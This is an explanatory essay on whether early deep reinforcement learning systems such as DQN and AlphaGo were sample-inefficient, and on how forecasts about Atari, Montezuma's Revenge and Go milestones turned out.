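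Lake and colleagues attributed the difference to knowledge that people bring to the game. Infants already expect objects to persist and be solid, and they treat other people as having goals. Lake and colleagues called this knowledge "start-up software" and left open how much of it people inherit and how much they learn in early infancy. They also stressed that people build causal models, which represent what makes things happen, and reuse parts of old ideas in new ones.

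Lake and colleagues drew their evidence on learning from a single example from handwriting. A standard test of digit recognition supplies 6,000 training images of each digit, and with that much data the best networks came close to human accuracy. A person can learn an unfamiliar character from one image. To make the comparison fairer, they cited an experiment in which networks trained on five alphabets, about 150 characters, before having to recognise new characters from one example each. The best networks were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 4% for people. Even after training on thirty alphabets, the networks made two to three times as many errors as people.

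The handwriting result is better evidence than the *Frostbite* result that the learning procedure was at fault, because the networks had some relevant background and still lagged. But the gap shrank as the background grew, which would also happen if the networks mainly lacked experience.

### How many games of Go had AlphaGo seen?

In Go, unlike Atari, the human experts have practised for most of their lives. In the LessWrong thread *[Link] AlphaGo*, a commenter who thought AlphaGo's win was a sign that general AI was near used this to answer critics who like to say that deep learning needs tons of data. The commenter wrote that the human brain needs tons of data too.

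The commenter imagined a 30-year-old professional who had played 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 20 years. That is 40,000 hours, or 40,000 games at about an hour each. Professionals also study published games, which may take as little as five minutes each. The commenter put the total at 100,000 to 1 million games, or 20 million to 200 million positions at 200 moves per game. DeepMind had trained AlphaGo on 160,000 human games containing 29 million positions, so the professional and AlphaGo seemed to have learned from similar numbers of games. The professional's games would also have been better, since AlphaGo's came mostly from amateurs.

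The lower figure is plausible, since a professional who had played 40,000 games would need to read another 60,000, which takes 5,000 hours at five minutes each. The upper figure is not plausible, since reading another 960,000 games would take 80,000 hours, or about eleven hours a day for twenty years on top of the full working week of play.

Elsewhere in the thread, someone objected to an estimate of 100,000 games over ten years because it came to 27.4 games a day. The person who made the estimate replied that students at Go schools skim old games in books and glance at other people's boards all day. Another participant thought 100,000 was too high but said professionals certainly study tens of thousands of games closely. Lake and colleagues estimated that Lee Sedol had played about 50,000 games in his life. Their figure is close to the commenter's 40,000, and because it counts only games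 he played, it does not conflict with a larger total that includes study.

More seriously, the comparison left out self-play. Silver and colleagues describe two rounds of it. DeepMind ran 1.28 million games (10,000 batches of 128) to strengthen the policy network, which proposes moves, then generated another 30 million to train the value network, which estimates who will win. It kept only one position from each of those 30 million games because, when it had trained the value network on complete human games, the network had memorised the results instead of learning to judge positions. Neighbouring positions in a game are nearly identical and share the same winner, which made memorisation possible.

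| Source of experience | Games | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| Professional, lower estimate | 100,000 | 20 million |
| Professional, upper estimate | 1 million | 200 million |
| AlphaGo, human games | 160,000 | 29.4 million |
| AlphaGo, self-play for the policy network | 1.28 million | about 256 million, at 200 per game |
| AlphaGo, self-play for the value network | 30 million | 30 million kept |

Including self-play, the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui had learned from more than 31 million games, over 300 times the plausible estimate for a professional and about 30 times the inflated one. DeepMind repeated the process with stronger versions before the match with Lee Sedol, and Lake and colleagues estimated that the total had by then reached 100 million games or more.

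The gap is much smaller in positions than in games. The table's three AlphaGo rows add up to about 315 million positions, roughly 16 times the lower estimate for a professional. Neither unit is obviously right, because AlphaGo kept only one position from each of the 30 million games but needed the rest of the game to find out who won. By either measure, AlphaGo had more practice than a professional, so the commenter's claim that the quantities were "very similar" holds only for the human games.

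Commenters also disagreed about how many times AlphaGo had gone over those human games. One said about 10 and another about 200. Both started from the same figure, 340 million training steps. DeepMind set aside 1 million of the 29.4 million positions for testing, which left 28.4 million for training. If each step used one position, the number of passes would be

$$\frac{340 \text{ million}}{28.4 \text{ million}} \approx 12$$

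But each step used a batch of 16 positions, so the correct figure is

$$\frac{340 \text{ million} \times 16}{28.4 \text{ million}} \approx 192$$

The commenter who gave the figure of 10 had left out the batch size. Some of these repetitions used a rotated or mirrored copy of the board, which is an easy way to get more training out of the same game.

The 192 passes should not count against AlphaGo's sample efficiency, since they went over the same games again. A professional who goes over a famous game twenty times has still seen one game. The number of passes measures how much computing DeepMind used on its data. The self-play games should count, because each one gave the program new information about which positions win.

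The commenter who thought general AI was near made another argument, which the corrected count doesn't refute. A machine can get through a professional's 40,000 hours of experience in a couple of weeks. If practice is that fast, it may not matter in practical terms that a machine needs 300 times as much of it. This is a complete answer for Go, since a program can play itself as often as its owners can afford. It is a poor answer for tasks such as running a company or treating a patient, where experience comes only at real-world speed and mistakes do harm.

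### Counting a person's earlier life

People who play *Frostbite* for the first time have spent years looking at moving objects, and most have played other video games. DQN started with random connection strengths. A reviewer of an early draft by Lake and colleagues objected that people and DQN are solving different tasks, rather than solving the same task differently. Some deep learning researchers went further and counted evolution as an immense period of earlier training whose results every human brain inherits.

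One LessWrong commenter estimated that a five-year-old has taken in perhaps 50 million seconds of video. The commenter treated ImageNet, the collection of a million labelled pictures on which researchers trained many vision networks, as equivalent to roughly 1 million seconds. By that estimate, the networks criticized for needing too much data had seen about a fiftieth as much as a small child.

Lake and colleagues accepted the objection and said it restated their own point. People never start from scratch, which in their view is why people learn so quickly. A machine meant to learn like a person would also need a rich starting point, and the open question was how to give it one.

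The objection defeats one version of the skeptical argument. DQN's 924 hours of play cannot show that its learning procedure was worse than the brain's, because the human players had been learning all their lives before they started and DQN began with no experience. A newborn would not do well at *Frostbite* either. Evolution makes the comparison even harder, since nobody knows how to convert it into hours of play.

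Another version of the objection remains. Whatever the reason, DQN lacked the knowledge that lets people learn quickly, and in 2016 nobody had shown that more training would supply it. The most direct attempt that Lake and colleagues discussed was Actor-Mimic, a program that first learned 13 Atari games by imitating expert networks, with about 18.5 hours of experience on each, and then moved on to new games. It needed 1 or 2 million frames to reach scores that took a DQN starting from scratch 4 or 5 million. The earlier experience helped, but 1 or 2 million frames is still about five to nine hours of play, and Lake and colleagues found informally that people reached the same scores in a few minutes.

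If networks needed so much practice only because they lacked background knowledge, then enough varied training should let them pick up new tasks quickly. Lake and colleagues sympathised with the hope that bigger datasets, richer tasks and more computing would be enough, but they were not sure it was realistic. Evolution could try out different brain structures, whereas ordinary training only adjusts the connections inside a structure that researchers have fixed in advance. They suspected that such training might never produce the right kind of knowledge, however much data the network had.

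### What forecasters expected

People in AI-risk circles soon turned the complaint about practice into forecasts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey from May and June 2016 of 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Several members of the survey team worked at the Future of Humanity Institute or AI Impacts. The team asked when AI would reach 32 milestones, borrowing examples and figures for some of them from Lake and colleagues. Between 32 and 44 people answered each of the questions below. The table gives the number of years until the chance of success reaches 50% in the combined forecasts.

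| Milestone | Years from 2016 |
|---|---|
| Beat human novices on half of Atari games after 20 minutes of play on each | 6.6 |
| Beat professional testers on all Atari games, with no limit on practice | 8.8 |
| Recognise a new object in real scenes after one labelled image | 9.4 |
| Play a randomly chosen computer game like a novice after under 10 minutes, with training on other games allowed | 12.4 |
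| Beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they have played | 17.6 |

AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol two or three months before researchers answered the Go question, yet they thought it would take until about 2034 for a system to do the same with a human amount of practice. They evidently saw AlphaGo's need for so many games as a serious limitation. They were less pessimistic about Atari, and expected the 20-minute milestone before the one that required beating testers on every game.

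The milestone that set no limit on practice was reached earlier than survey respondents had expected. DeepMind announced in 2020 that a program called Agent57 had beaten the human baseline on all 57 games in the usual set. Grace (2020) concluded in *Atari early* that the task was more likely than not feasible by then. The typical respondent had given it a 10% chance by 2021, although only 19 people had answered that version of the question. The early success is weak evidence about sample efficiency, because the question let a program practise for as long as its designers liked.

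At the start of 2017, Miles Brundage gave a 70% probability that, within the year, a program would match the median Atari score of A3C, a 2016 DeepMind method, using 5% as much data. That would have doubled the data efficiency of the best method he knew of. He marked the forecast true in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage 2018) because of Rainbow, a program that combined several recent improvements to DQN.

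Whether the forecast had come true was a close call, mainly because nobody could easily establish how much data A3C had used. Brundage looked at a graph and judged that Rainbow passed A3C's score within 10 million frames. Marc Bellemare, an Atari researcher who helped with the review, first assumed that A3C had used 320 million frames, which put Rainbow at 7% or 8% and made the forecast false. He then compared figures from two other papers, concluded that A3C had probably used about a billion frames, and changed his answer.

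The forecast shows that data efficiency was improving quickly by 2017, even in a program whose designers were not mainly aiming for fast learning. There was still a lot of room for improvement, since 10 million frames is about 46 hours of play.

### Two hours of Atari

By 2021 researchers had a standard test for learning from little data. It covers 26 Atari games and allows about two hours of play on each, as much as DeepMind's human tester had. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduced EfficientZero, the first program to beat the human scores on both the mean and the median in this test.

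| Program | Play per game | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 200 million frames, about 38 days | 220% | 96% |
| EfficientZero | about 2 hours | 190% | 116% |

Both rows use the human-normalised scale and the same 26 games. EfficientZero did better than the human on 14 of them. It used one five-hundredth of DQN's data and had a higher median score than DQN but a somewhat lower mean.

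EfficientZero built on MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns its own model of a game and uses the model to look ahead. Rewards provide little information for training such a model, since each one is a single number and many steps bring no reward. EfficientZero also predicts an internal description of the next screen and compares it with a description of the actual screen. The comparison gives the program hundreds of numbers to learn from at every step.

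In November 2021 the result became part of an argument between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected fairly gradual progress toward very powerful AI. Yudkowsky thought that a sudden jump in sample efficiency, in what he considered the part of the field closest to general AI, counted against that view. He cared more about how many frames the previous best program would have needed to match EfficientZero's scores than about how much higher those scores were. Gwern guessed that an efficient version of MuZero would have needed about four times as many frames.

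Christiano suspected that the true figure was higher, but he did not find a fourfold gain in a year very surprising. Few people had worked on the problem, and he guessed that the two previous years had brought gains of about fourfold and twofold. He also thought the test was not very interesting. He argued that learning Atari from so few frames mostly means learning to see the game, which has little to do with how people learn a game quickly.

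If he was right about that, the result is awkward for the skeptics of 2016 as well as for Yudkowsky. The skeptics had treated the gap between two hours and 38 days as a sign that something was missing. EfficientZero closed the gap on a typical game, yet it still had to learn each game separately and started with no information about bears or igloos. Either the missing ingredient was smaller than the skeptics had thought, or hours of practice had been a poor way to detect it. The views of Lake and colleagues hold up better than most, because they had recommended programs that build models and plan with them, as EfficientZero does. However, its models contain none of the knowledge of physics and psychology that they thought people relied on.

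EfficientZero's result does not show whether the survey's 20-minute milestone has been met. The program had six times as much practice as that question allowed, but it was also compared with a stronger player than a novice. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) extended the approach to continuous control, in which an action is an amount, such as how hard to push, rather than a choice between buttons.

### Learning unfamiliar games

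Language models changed the comparison more than any Atari program did, because they start a new task with a lot of background knowledge. A large model can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, without further training. This supports the people who had blamed DQN's slowness on its lack of prior experience, at least for tasks that people can describe in words. But models train on vastly more text than a person ever reads. If we count all of a model's experience, as defenders of deep learning once asked critics to do for people, the model still learned less from each piece of data.

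Playing unfamiliar games is closer to what Lake and colleagues had asked of a machine playing *Frostbite*. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests players on such games without instructions, so they have to work out the rules and the goal as they play. The survey's question about playing a random computer game after ten minutes was similar. It set no limit on earlier training with other games, and respondents expected a 50% chance of success only around the end of 2028. ARC-AGI-3 cannot settle the survey's question, though, because its designers made the games for the test instead of drawing them at random from the games people play.

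## What did failure at Montezuma's Revenge show?

DQN learned most Atari games slowly, but it hardly learned *Montezuma's Revenge* at all. After the usual 38 days of practice, its average score was zero, while DeepMind's human tester averaged 4,367 points.

The player guides an explorer through an underground temple. In the first room, the explorer must climb down a ladder, cross to a rope, climb down a second ladder, jump over a rolling skull and climb a third ladder to a key. The explorer must then carry the key back to one of two locked doors. The player scores no points until the explorer touches the key, and loses a life for most mistakes on the way. The first level has 24 rooms, each with its own traps.

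### Why DQN scored zero

If every reward so far has been zero, DQN's estimates settle near zero for every action, so they don't favor climbing a ladder over standing still. DQN can't learn which actions are better until its random moves happen to earn a reward.

This is the problem of sparse reward, in which points come only after a long series of right actions. Suppose the first reward requires ten correct choices in a row, each from 18 joystick actions. A program that chooses uniformly at random succeeds once in

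$$18^{10} \approx 3.6 \text{ trillion}$$

tries. At DQN's fifteen decisions per second, that would take about 75,000 years.

The example greatly simplifies the real game. Reaching the key takes far more than ten decisions, but many routes lead there, several joystick actions often do the same thing, and a wasted step may do no harm. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) puts the actual rate for random play at about one reward in half a million steps, or roughly nine hours of play.

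DQN practised for 38 days, but it played mostly at random only during its first million frames. Even purely random play, which finds the key about once every nine hours, would have found it only about twice in that time. Each find would also have taught the program little. DQN trained on a batch of 32 experiences after every fourth action, so any single experience came up about eight times before the memory dropped it. Value estimates spread backwards from a reward one decision at a time, so eight repetitions would mostly have taught the network about the last step before the key.

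Extra practice helps little when rewards are this far apart. Salimans and Chen illustrate this with a toy problem in which an agent walks along a cliff and has two actions at each step. One takes it forward, and the other sends it over the edge and back to the start. Random play needs on the order of 2^N steps to reach the end of a cliff N steps long. That is about a million for a cliff of 20 steps and two million for one of 21, so the agent needs twice as much practice to get one step further.

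### Two readings of the zero

One could conclude from DQN's score of zero that it lacked abilities any child brings to the game, such as planning, curiosity about the next room, and knowing what a key is for. A narrower reading is that DQN explored badly. A program that relies on random moves to find its first points will rarely find points that are far away, whatever its other abilities.

Outside AI-risk circles, Lake and colleagues had made the broader argument about *Frostbite*, and it applies at least as well to *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game about keys and doors. DeepMind's own paper had also attributed the failure to the need for longer plans. Within AI-risk circles, the 2016 survey of machine learning researchers used similar language. Its question about Atari, which Grace reprints, describes games like *Frostbite* as ones that "require planning to achieve sub-goals". Miles Brundage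 leaned toward the narrower reading. He called *Montezuma's Revenge* a hard exploration problem and expected somebody to solve it soon.

If DQN failed mainly because it explored poorly, a better way of exploring should raise its score a lot, even if the rest of the program stays much the same. If it failed because it couldn't plan or understand objects, better exploration should help only a little. In 2016, a team at DeepMind ran an experiment that came close to testing this.

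### Rewarding the program for new screens

For small problems, researchers already had a method called count-based exploration. The program counts how often it has visited each situation and gets a bonus for visiting rare ones. Simple counting fails on Atari games because almost every screen is new, so nearly every count is zero. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) replaced the count with an estimate called a pseudo-count.

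Their program learns a density model, which gives every screen a probability based on the screens it has already seen. The model shrinks each screen to 42 by 42 pixels in a few shades of grey and predicts each pixel from its neighbours, mainly those above and to the left. Let ρ (rho) be the probability of a screen before the program sees it, and ρ′ the probability that the model would give the same screen straight afterwards. If the model were simply counting, it would have seen this screen N̂ times out of n̂ screens in total, and one more sighting would add 1 to both:

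$$\rho = \frac{\hat N}{\hat n} \qquad\qquad \rho' = \frac{\hat N + 1}{\hat n + 1}$$

The program knows ρ and ρ′, so it can solve the two equations for the pseudo-count:

$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho' - \rho}$$

Suppose the model gives a screen a probability of 2%. If one more sighting raises this to 2.97%, the model is still learning a lot from the screen, and the pseudo-count is about 2. If the probability only rises to 2.01%, the pseudo-count is about 196. A sighting of one screen also raises the probability of similar screens, so a screen can count as familiar even if those exact pixels have never appeared.

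At each step the program adds a bonus to the game's own reward:

$$\text{bonus} = \frac{0.05}{\sqrt{\hat N + 0.01}}$$

The bonus is 0.5 for an entirely new screen, about 0.035 for a screen with a pseudo-count of 2, and less than 0.004 for one with a pseudo-count of 196. It gives the program something to learn from long before it reaches the key, and it shrinks as a room becomes familiar.

After 50 million frames, the program with the bonus had visited 15 of the 24 rooms, compared with two for the same kind of program without it. Its average score was 2,461 at that point and 3,439 after 100 million frames, half as many as DQN had used. The later score was 79% of the tester's, just above the 75% that DeepMind counted as human-level.

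Besides adding the bonus, the team trained the network partly on the total reward that it went on to collect in each game, which credits earlier decisions for a distant reward much faster than DQN's rule does. Without this change, the program with the bonus still explored far more than the program without it, but its play soon got worse. A follow-up, *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), tried a neural network as the density model. Salimans and Chen list its score as 3,705.5, only slightly above the earlier average.

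Results also varied a lot from run to run. Bellemare and colleagues trained the program five times, and one run consistently scored 6,600, nearly twice the average. When they added the bonus to A3C, another DeepMind learning method, the average after 200 million frames was only 1,127. It fell to 142.5 if the program treated each lost life as the end of the game. On *Pitfall!*, another game with sparse rewards, A3C with the bonus still scored below zero.

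### Brundage's forecast

At the start of 2017, Brundage gave a 70% probability that some program would score more than 120% of the tester's score, or about 5,240 points, by the end of the year. He thought the forecast would seem bolder to casual observers, who had heard that the game was hard for AI, than to people who followed Atari research closely. Programs had already scored around DeepMind's human-level threshold, so the forecast required an improvement of about half in a year.

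In his review the following January, Brundage marked the forecast false. After making it, he had noticed that the run with 6,600 points, about 151% of the tester's score, was already in the 2016 paper. He had not specified an average or a best case, so on a literal reading the forecast had come true before he made it. But he decided not to count the run because the result did not reproduce across random seeds (the starting numbers that make training runs differ) or settings, and researchers usually report an average of several runs. Marc Bellemare, who helped him with the review, had led the work on the 2016 paper.

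I think that ruling was fair, though it worsened Brundage's score. He graded himself with a Brier score, the average squared gap between his probabilities and what happened. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. He scored 0.22, and would have scored about 0.19 if he had counted the lucky run.

The choice between a best run and an average also affects whether the 2017 score counts as progress. Salimans and Chen's table of earlier results lists 6,600 for pseudo-counts, so the 3,705.5 of 2017 looks like a decline, but it was a small improvement when measured by the average. Either way, progress in 2017 was slower than Brundage had expected.

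### How later programs beat the game

Scores jumped in 2018, partly because researchers gave their programs more help. Salimans and Chen recorded one human playthrough worth 71,500 points, using a tool that let the player rewind and correct mistakes. They started their program just before the end of the recording and moved the starting point back each time the program did well enough from there. The program therefore never had to find a long sequence of moves by chance. On the toy cliff, this method cuts the work for 20 steps from about a million to roughly 400.

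Their program scored 74,500, slightly more than the player in the recording. Training required the recording, the ability to reset the game to any point in it, and about 50 billion frames of play, or 26 years. The score fell to about 10,000 when the researchers made the game randomly repeat a quarter of the program's actions.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, used neither kind of help. In their program, a neural network with random, fixed connection strengths turns each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict those numbers. The prediction error is small for screens like those the second network has trained on and large for unfamiliar ones, so the program can use the error as its bonus.

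A program rewarded for failing to predict the next screen can get stuck in front of anything random. The usual example is a television showing static, which stays unpredictable. Random network distillation avoids this problem because the fixed network always produces the same output for the same screen.

The program averaged about 8,150 points. It often found 22 of the 24 rooms and occasionally finished the first level. Burda and colleagues also trained versions that ignored the game's score and used only the bonus for new screens. These versions consistently found more than half the rooms, and in the best configuration, four out of five runs included a game that scored 6,700 points, which is above the tester's average.

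A month later, researchers at Uber announced Go-Explore. They thought programs driven by a bonus tend to lose track of promising places, because the bonus wears off before the program has explored what lies beyond. Go-Explore keeps a list of the places it has reached, returns to one by restoring a saved simulator state, and explores from there with random actions. Once it has found a high-scoring route, a second phase trains a neural network to follow it reliably, using Salimans and Chen's method of starting near the end.

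Go-Explore averaged about 43,000 points without built-in knowledge of the game, and over 650,000 when the researchers told it which features of the screen mattered, such as the room number and the keys in hand. It restored saved game states, which is easy in an emulator but impossible for most robots, so the comparison with earlier programs was uneven. The Uber team later built a version that learned to walk back to a saved place instead.

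DeepMind's Agent57, announced in March 2020, used neither demonstrations nor resets. It combined two bonuses, one for screens that were new within the current game and one, based on random network distillation, for screens that were new over the whole of training. It also learned how much to explore at different stages. It beat the human baseline on 57 games, including *Montezuma's Revenge*.

| Program | Score on *Montezuma's Revenge* | Special help |
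|---|---|---|
| DQN, 2015 | 0 | None |
| Pseudo-counts, 2016 | 3,439 on average, 6,600 in one run | None |
| One demonstration, 2018 | 74,500 | Human recording and resets |
| Random network distillation, 2018 | About 8,150 | None |
| Go-Explore, 2018 | About 43,000 | Resets |
| Agent57, 2020 | Above the human baseline | None |

If only programs without special help count, Brundage's forecast came true about ten months late. Later forecasters did worse. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, 35 people answered *What will the highest score of any ML model* (2021), predicting the best score by February 2023 for a program without built-in knowledge of the game. Their median prediction was about 1.08 million, but the actual best was 43,791, roughly what Go-Explore had scored before the question opened. Perhaps researchers had lost interest in the game once programs could beat the tester.

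### The all-Atari milestone

Agent57's success also suggests that the 2016 survey's milestone on all Atari games was reached early. The typical respondent gave it a 50% chance of being reached by 2026. The question ruled out game-specific knowledge, and a task counted as feasible in the survey once one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to.

To judge the milestone, Grace had to decide whether 57 games out of several hundred could stand for "all Atari games". Fifty of the 57 had been drawn at random from 123 games that met some basic conditions, such as having a single-player mode, so success on those games was decent evidence about the rest.

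The milestone arrived about six years before the date by which respondents had given it even odds, though Grace advised waiting for more milestones before reading much into it. Agent57 beat the testers without a component that sets sub-goals and plans how to reach them, which counts against one assumption in the question's wording.

### A missing method or a missing faculty?

The 2016 experiment already supported the narrower reading. Neither program could look ahead, yet one reached 15 rooms and the other reached two. In the reading notes *Bellemare, et al., 2016* (2016), a blogger was intrigued that the program had managed the game's sub-goals without any form of memory for long-term behaviour. Go-Explore is an even clearer case, because its first phase found its way through the temple without knowing what a key was for. It used random actions and a list of places, with no neural network.

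DQN's score of zero was therefore good evidence that it lacked a method it needed, but poor evidence that it lacked an ability such as planning. The skeptics were right that DQN could not plan and did not understand keys. But later programs with the same limitations beat the human tester, so those limitations can't be what kept DQN at zero. By the same reasoning, beating the game did not show that a program had acquired those abilities.

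A limit on practice would make the game a better test. People who see a key and a locked door don't need to try everything else in the room first. One popular forecasting question about a weak form of general AI required a system that could, among other things, explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play. Most of Burda and colleagues' experiments ran for 1.97 billion frames, which is over 9,000 hours. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) set the limit at 30 minutes and was still open in August 2025.

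By 2026, other games had provided better evidence about the missing faculty. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on unfamiliar games in September, using a standard set-up that let it keep notes as it played. Its notes recorded the state of a puzzle and what each control did. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning from outside the AI-risk circles, had campaigned for nearly a decade for systems that build such symbolic models of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) felt vindicated, though he wanted to know how robust the ability was. If this ability is what DQN lacked, the programs that beat *Montezuma's Revenge* did so without it.

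## How much of AlphaGo was learning, and how much was search in a perfect simulator?

Unlike DQN, AlphaGo could look ahead, because the rules of Go fix exactly which position follows any move. Skeptics on LessWrong suspected that much of AlphaGo's strength came from this lookahead and from a large collection of human games, and that neither is available for most real problems. Most of the evidence needed to check this is in DeepMind's AlphaGo paper, which reports how long each stage of training took and how well the program played with parts switched off.

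### Four weeks of training

AlphaGo's policy network began by imitating people. For each position from a human game, training made the human's move more probable. The network has 13 layers and takes in the board as 48 grids, each 19 by 19. Some grids mark where the stones are, and others hold facts that follow from the rules, such as how many stones a move would capture. Two more hold the result of a small hand-written calculation about ladders, a chasing sequence that beginners learn. The most accurate version picked the human's move in 57% of positions it had not trained on, compared with 44% for the best network from any other group.

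Silver and colleagues also trained a much cruder program, the rollout policy, which compares small patterns of stones. It picks the move the human played only 24% of the time, but it takes two millionths of a second per move, while the policy network takes about 1,500 times as long.

In the next stage, a copy of the policy network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. If ρ (rho) stands for the network's weights, each move changes them as follows:

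$$\Delta\rho \;\propto\; \frac{\partial \log p_\rho(a_t \mid s_t)}{\partial \rho}\; z_t$$

Here p(a | s) is the probability the network gave to the move it played, and z is +1 if that player won and −1 if it lost. The derivative gives the direction of change that makes the move more likely. The rule therefore makes every move by the winner, including blunders, a little more likely and every move by the loser a little less likely. Players blunder more often in games they lose, so over a million games the network learns to avoid blunders. After a day of this training, the network beat the version trained only on human games in more than 80% of their matches.

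The strengthened network then chose most of the moves in the 30 million self-play games that trained the value network. A single estimate from the value network was nearly as accurate as playing the position out many times with the strengthened network, and used 15,000 times less computation.

| Stage | Training data | Time on 50 graphics chips |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network, imitation | 28.4 million human positions | About 3 weeks |
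| Policy network, self-play | 1.28 million games | 1 day |
| Value network | 30 million self-play positions | 1 week |

Imitation thus took about 21 of the 29 days of training, and reinforcement learning in the strict sense took one. The value network's week could count as either supervised or reinforcement learning. The network learned to predict known results, which is supervised learning, but those results came from games that a reinforcement-trained network had played.

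### How AlphaGo chose a move

During a game, AlphaGo builds a tree of possible continuations by running many simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and moves down the tree, at every step taking the move a with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Q is the average result so far of simulations that went through the move, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. (In DQN, Q was a network's prediction.) P is the probability the policy network assigns to the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and the sum is the total number of tries from that position. DeepMind set the constant c to 5.

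Suppose the search has run 100 simulations from a position. Move A has had 80 of them, with an average result of 0.10 and a probability of 40% from the policy network. Its total is 0.10 + 5 × 0.4 × 10/81, or about 0.35. Move B has had 20, with an average of 0.05 and a probability of 20%, so its total is about 0.53. The search tries B next because B has had far fewer simulations, even though A has the better average so far. An untried move with a probability of 0.1% gets only 0.05, so the search skips it for now. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, and skipping moves like this one accounts for most of the reduction in search.

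When a simulation reaches a position at the edge of the tree, AlphaGo evaluates it in two ways and averages the results. The value network estimates who will win, and the fast rollout policy plays the game to the end. If the value network gives 0.4 and the rollout ends in a loss, which counts as −1, the position is valued at −0.3. The program then includes that value in the average for each move that led there. When time runs out, it plays the move it has tried most often.

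The probabilities P came from the network trained only to imitate people. The version trained by reinforcement learning through self-play was the stronger player on its own, but AlphaGo did worse when the search used it. Silver and colleagues presumed this was because people choose a wider variety of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. DeepMind therefore left the reinforcement learning network out of the finished program, but used it to produce the games that the value network learned from.

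### Switching off the parts

DeepMind ran a tournament between versions of AlphaGo with different parts missing and rated them on the Elo scale, on which a 230-point lead means winning about 79% of games. Each version ran on the same hardware, with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs, and had five seconds per move. In versions without the policy network, a simpler pattern-matching program supplied the move probabilities.

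| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Full AlphaGo on one machine | 2,890 |
| Search without the value network | 2,416 |
| Search without rollouts | 2,177 |
| Search without the policy network | 2,077 |
| Search with only the value network | 1,655 |
| Policy network alone, no search | 1,517 |
| Search with only rollouts, no neural networks | 1,457 |

The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui ran on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips spread across many machines, and had a rating of 3,140. Fan Hui had a rating of 2,908, and Crazy Stone, the strongest of the other programs, had 1,929.

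The policy network without search and the search without neural networks were about equally strong, and Crazy Stone was well ahead of both. Combining the policy network with search gave a rating of 2,416, and adding the value network raised it by another 474 points. Removing search from the full program lowers its rating by 1,373 points, and removing both neural networks lowers it by 1,433. The full program would almost never lose to either reduced version. AlphaGo thus depended on learning and search to about the same degree, and neither alone would have produced a strong professional player.

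### The skeptics' case

In the LessWrong thread *[Link] AlphaGo*, one participant thought that supervised learning only got AlphaGo started and that the main learning happened in self-play. Another asked for a source. A skeptic went through the training times and pointed out that only the value network depended on reinforcement learning. Without it, AlphaGo would still have beaten every other program, though not the human champion. The skeptic concluded that reinforcement learning was needed for the final performance but "was not the most important ingredient".

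The ratings support this, since removing the value network lowered AlphaGo's rating less than removing either the policy network or the rollouts. AlphaGo also relied more on human games than the skeptic mentioned, because its rollout policy was trained on human moves too, and self-play started from the network that imitated people.

One commenter noted that Go, like chess and checkers, has no chance events and no hidden information, and doubted that AlphaGo's techniques would "scale well to more general domains" that have both. The commenter cautioned readers against putting too much weight on this doubt, since neural networks might cope with noise better than hand-written rules do.

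Another argument concerned credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions deserve credit for a result. One participant thought this problem did not exist in Go, and concluded that the work did not help solve AI at all. A program can play a short game to the end and then credit every move with the result, as DeepMind's rule does. The participant thought general AI might need something more like regret, in which a person realises that one decision was the mistake, or resolves to be more careful in certain kinds of situations.

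A critic of this view replied that estimating how good a position is solves much of the problem, because a program that can compare the board before and after a move can tell how much the move helped. The critic agreed that judging positions is much easier in Go than in a more complicated world but denied that it was trivial. That seems right, since Silver and colleagues mention a long-standing belief that Go was too complex for anyone to write a usable program to do it.

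Andrej Karpathy, a deep learning researcher then at OpenAI, made the fullest version of the case in a May 2017 blog post, *AlphaGo, in context*. He was not part of the AI-risk circles. He considered AlphaGo's components fairly standard, though DeepMind had combined them in a new way, and he listed seven properties of Go that the program exploited. He then asked what would happen if someone tried the same approach on a robot that picks items off warehouse shelves.

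| Property of Go | The warehouse robot |
|---|---|
| The same moves always lead to the same position | Motors carry out commands imprecisely |
| Both players see everything | The robot may have to look for an item |
| Each turn offers a fixed list of moves | Forces and positions vary continuously |
| The program has a perfect simulator, the game itself | Simulators get physical contact wrong |
| A game lasts about 200 moves | A task may take many more steps |
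| The program can win or lose millions of times | Practice is slow, and failures can damage the robot |
| Huge records of human play exist | Few recorded demonstrations exist |

Karpathy found that the robot lacked nearly all of these advantages, so he expected any successful approach to look very different.

The simulator matters most for the search. Every line in AlphaGo's tree correctly shows what would happen if the players made those moves. If a simulator is right about each step 99% of the time, a line of 50 steps is right throughout only about 60% of the time (0.99 to the power of 50). Search also tends to make errors worse, because it looks for the line with the best result, and a line can look good because the simulator is wrong about it. A perfect simulator makes looking ahead reliable and practice games easy to generate, but Go is still difficult because simple rules can have consequences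 that are very hard to foresee.

### Replies from AlphaGo's admirers

DeepMind had evidence against the charge that AlphaGo was mainly a search program. Without looking ahead, the self-play policy network won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest free Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move. Silver and colleagues wrote in their summary that the networks alone played as well as the best programs using Monte Carlo tree search.

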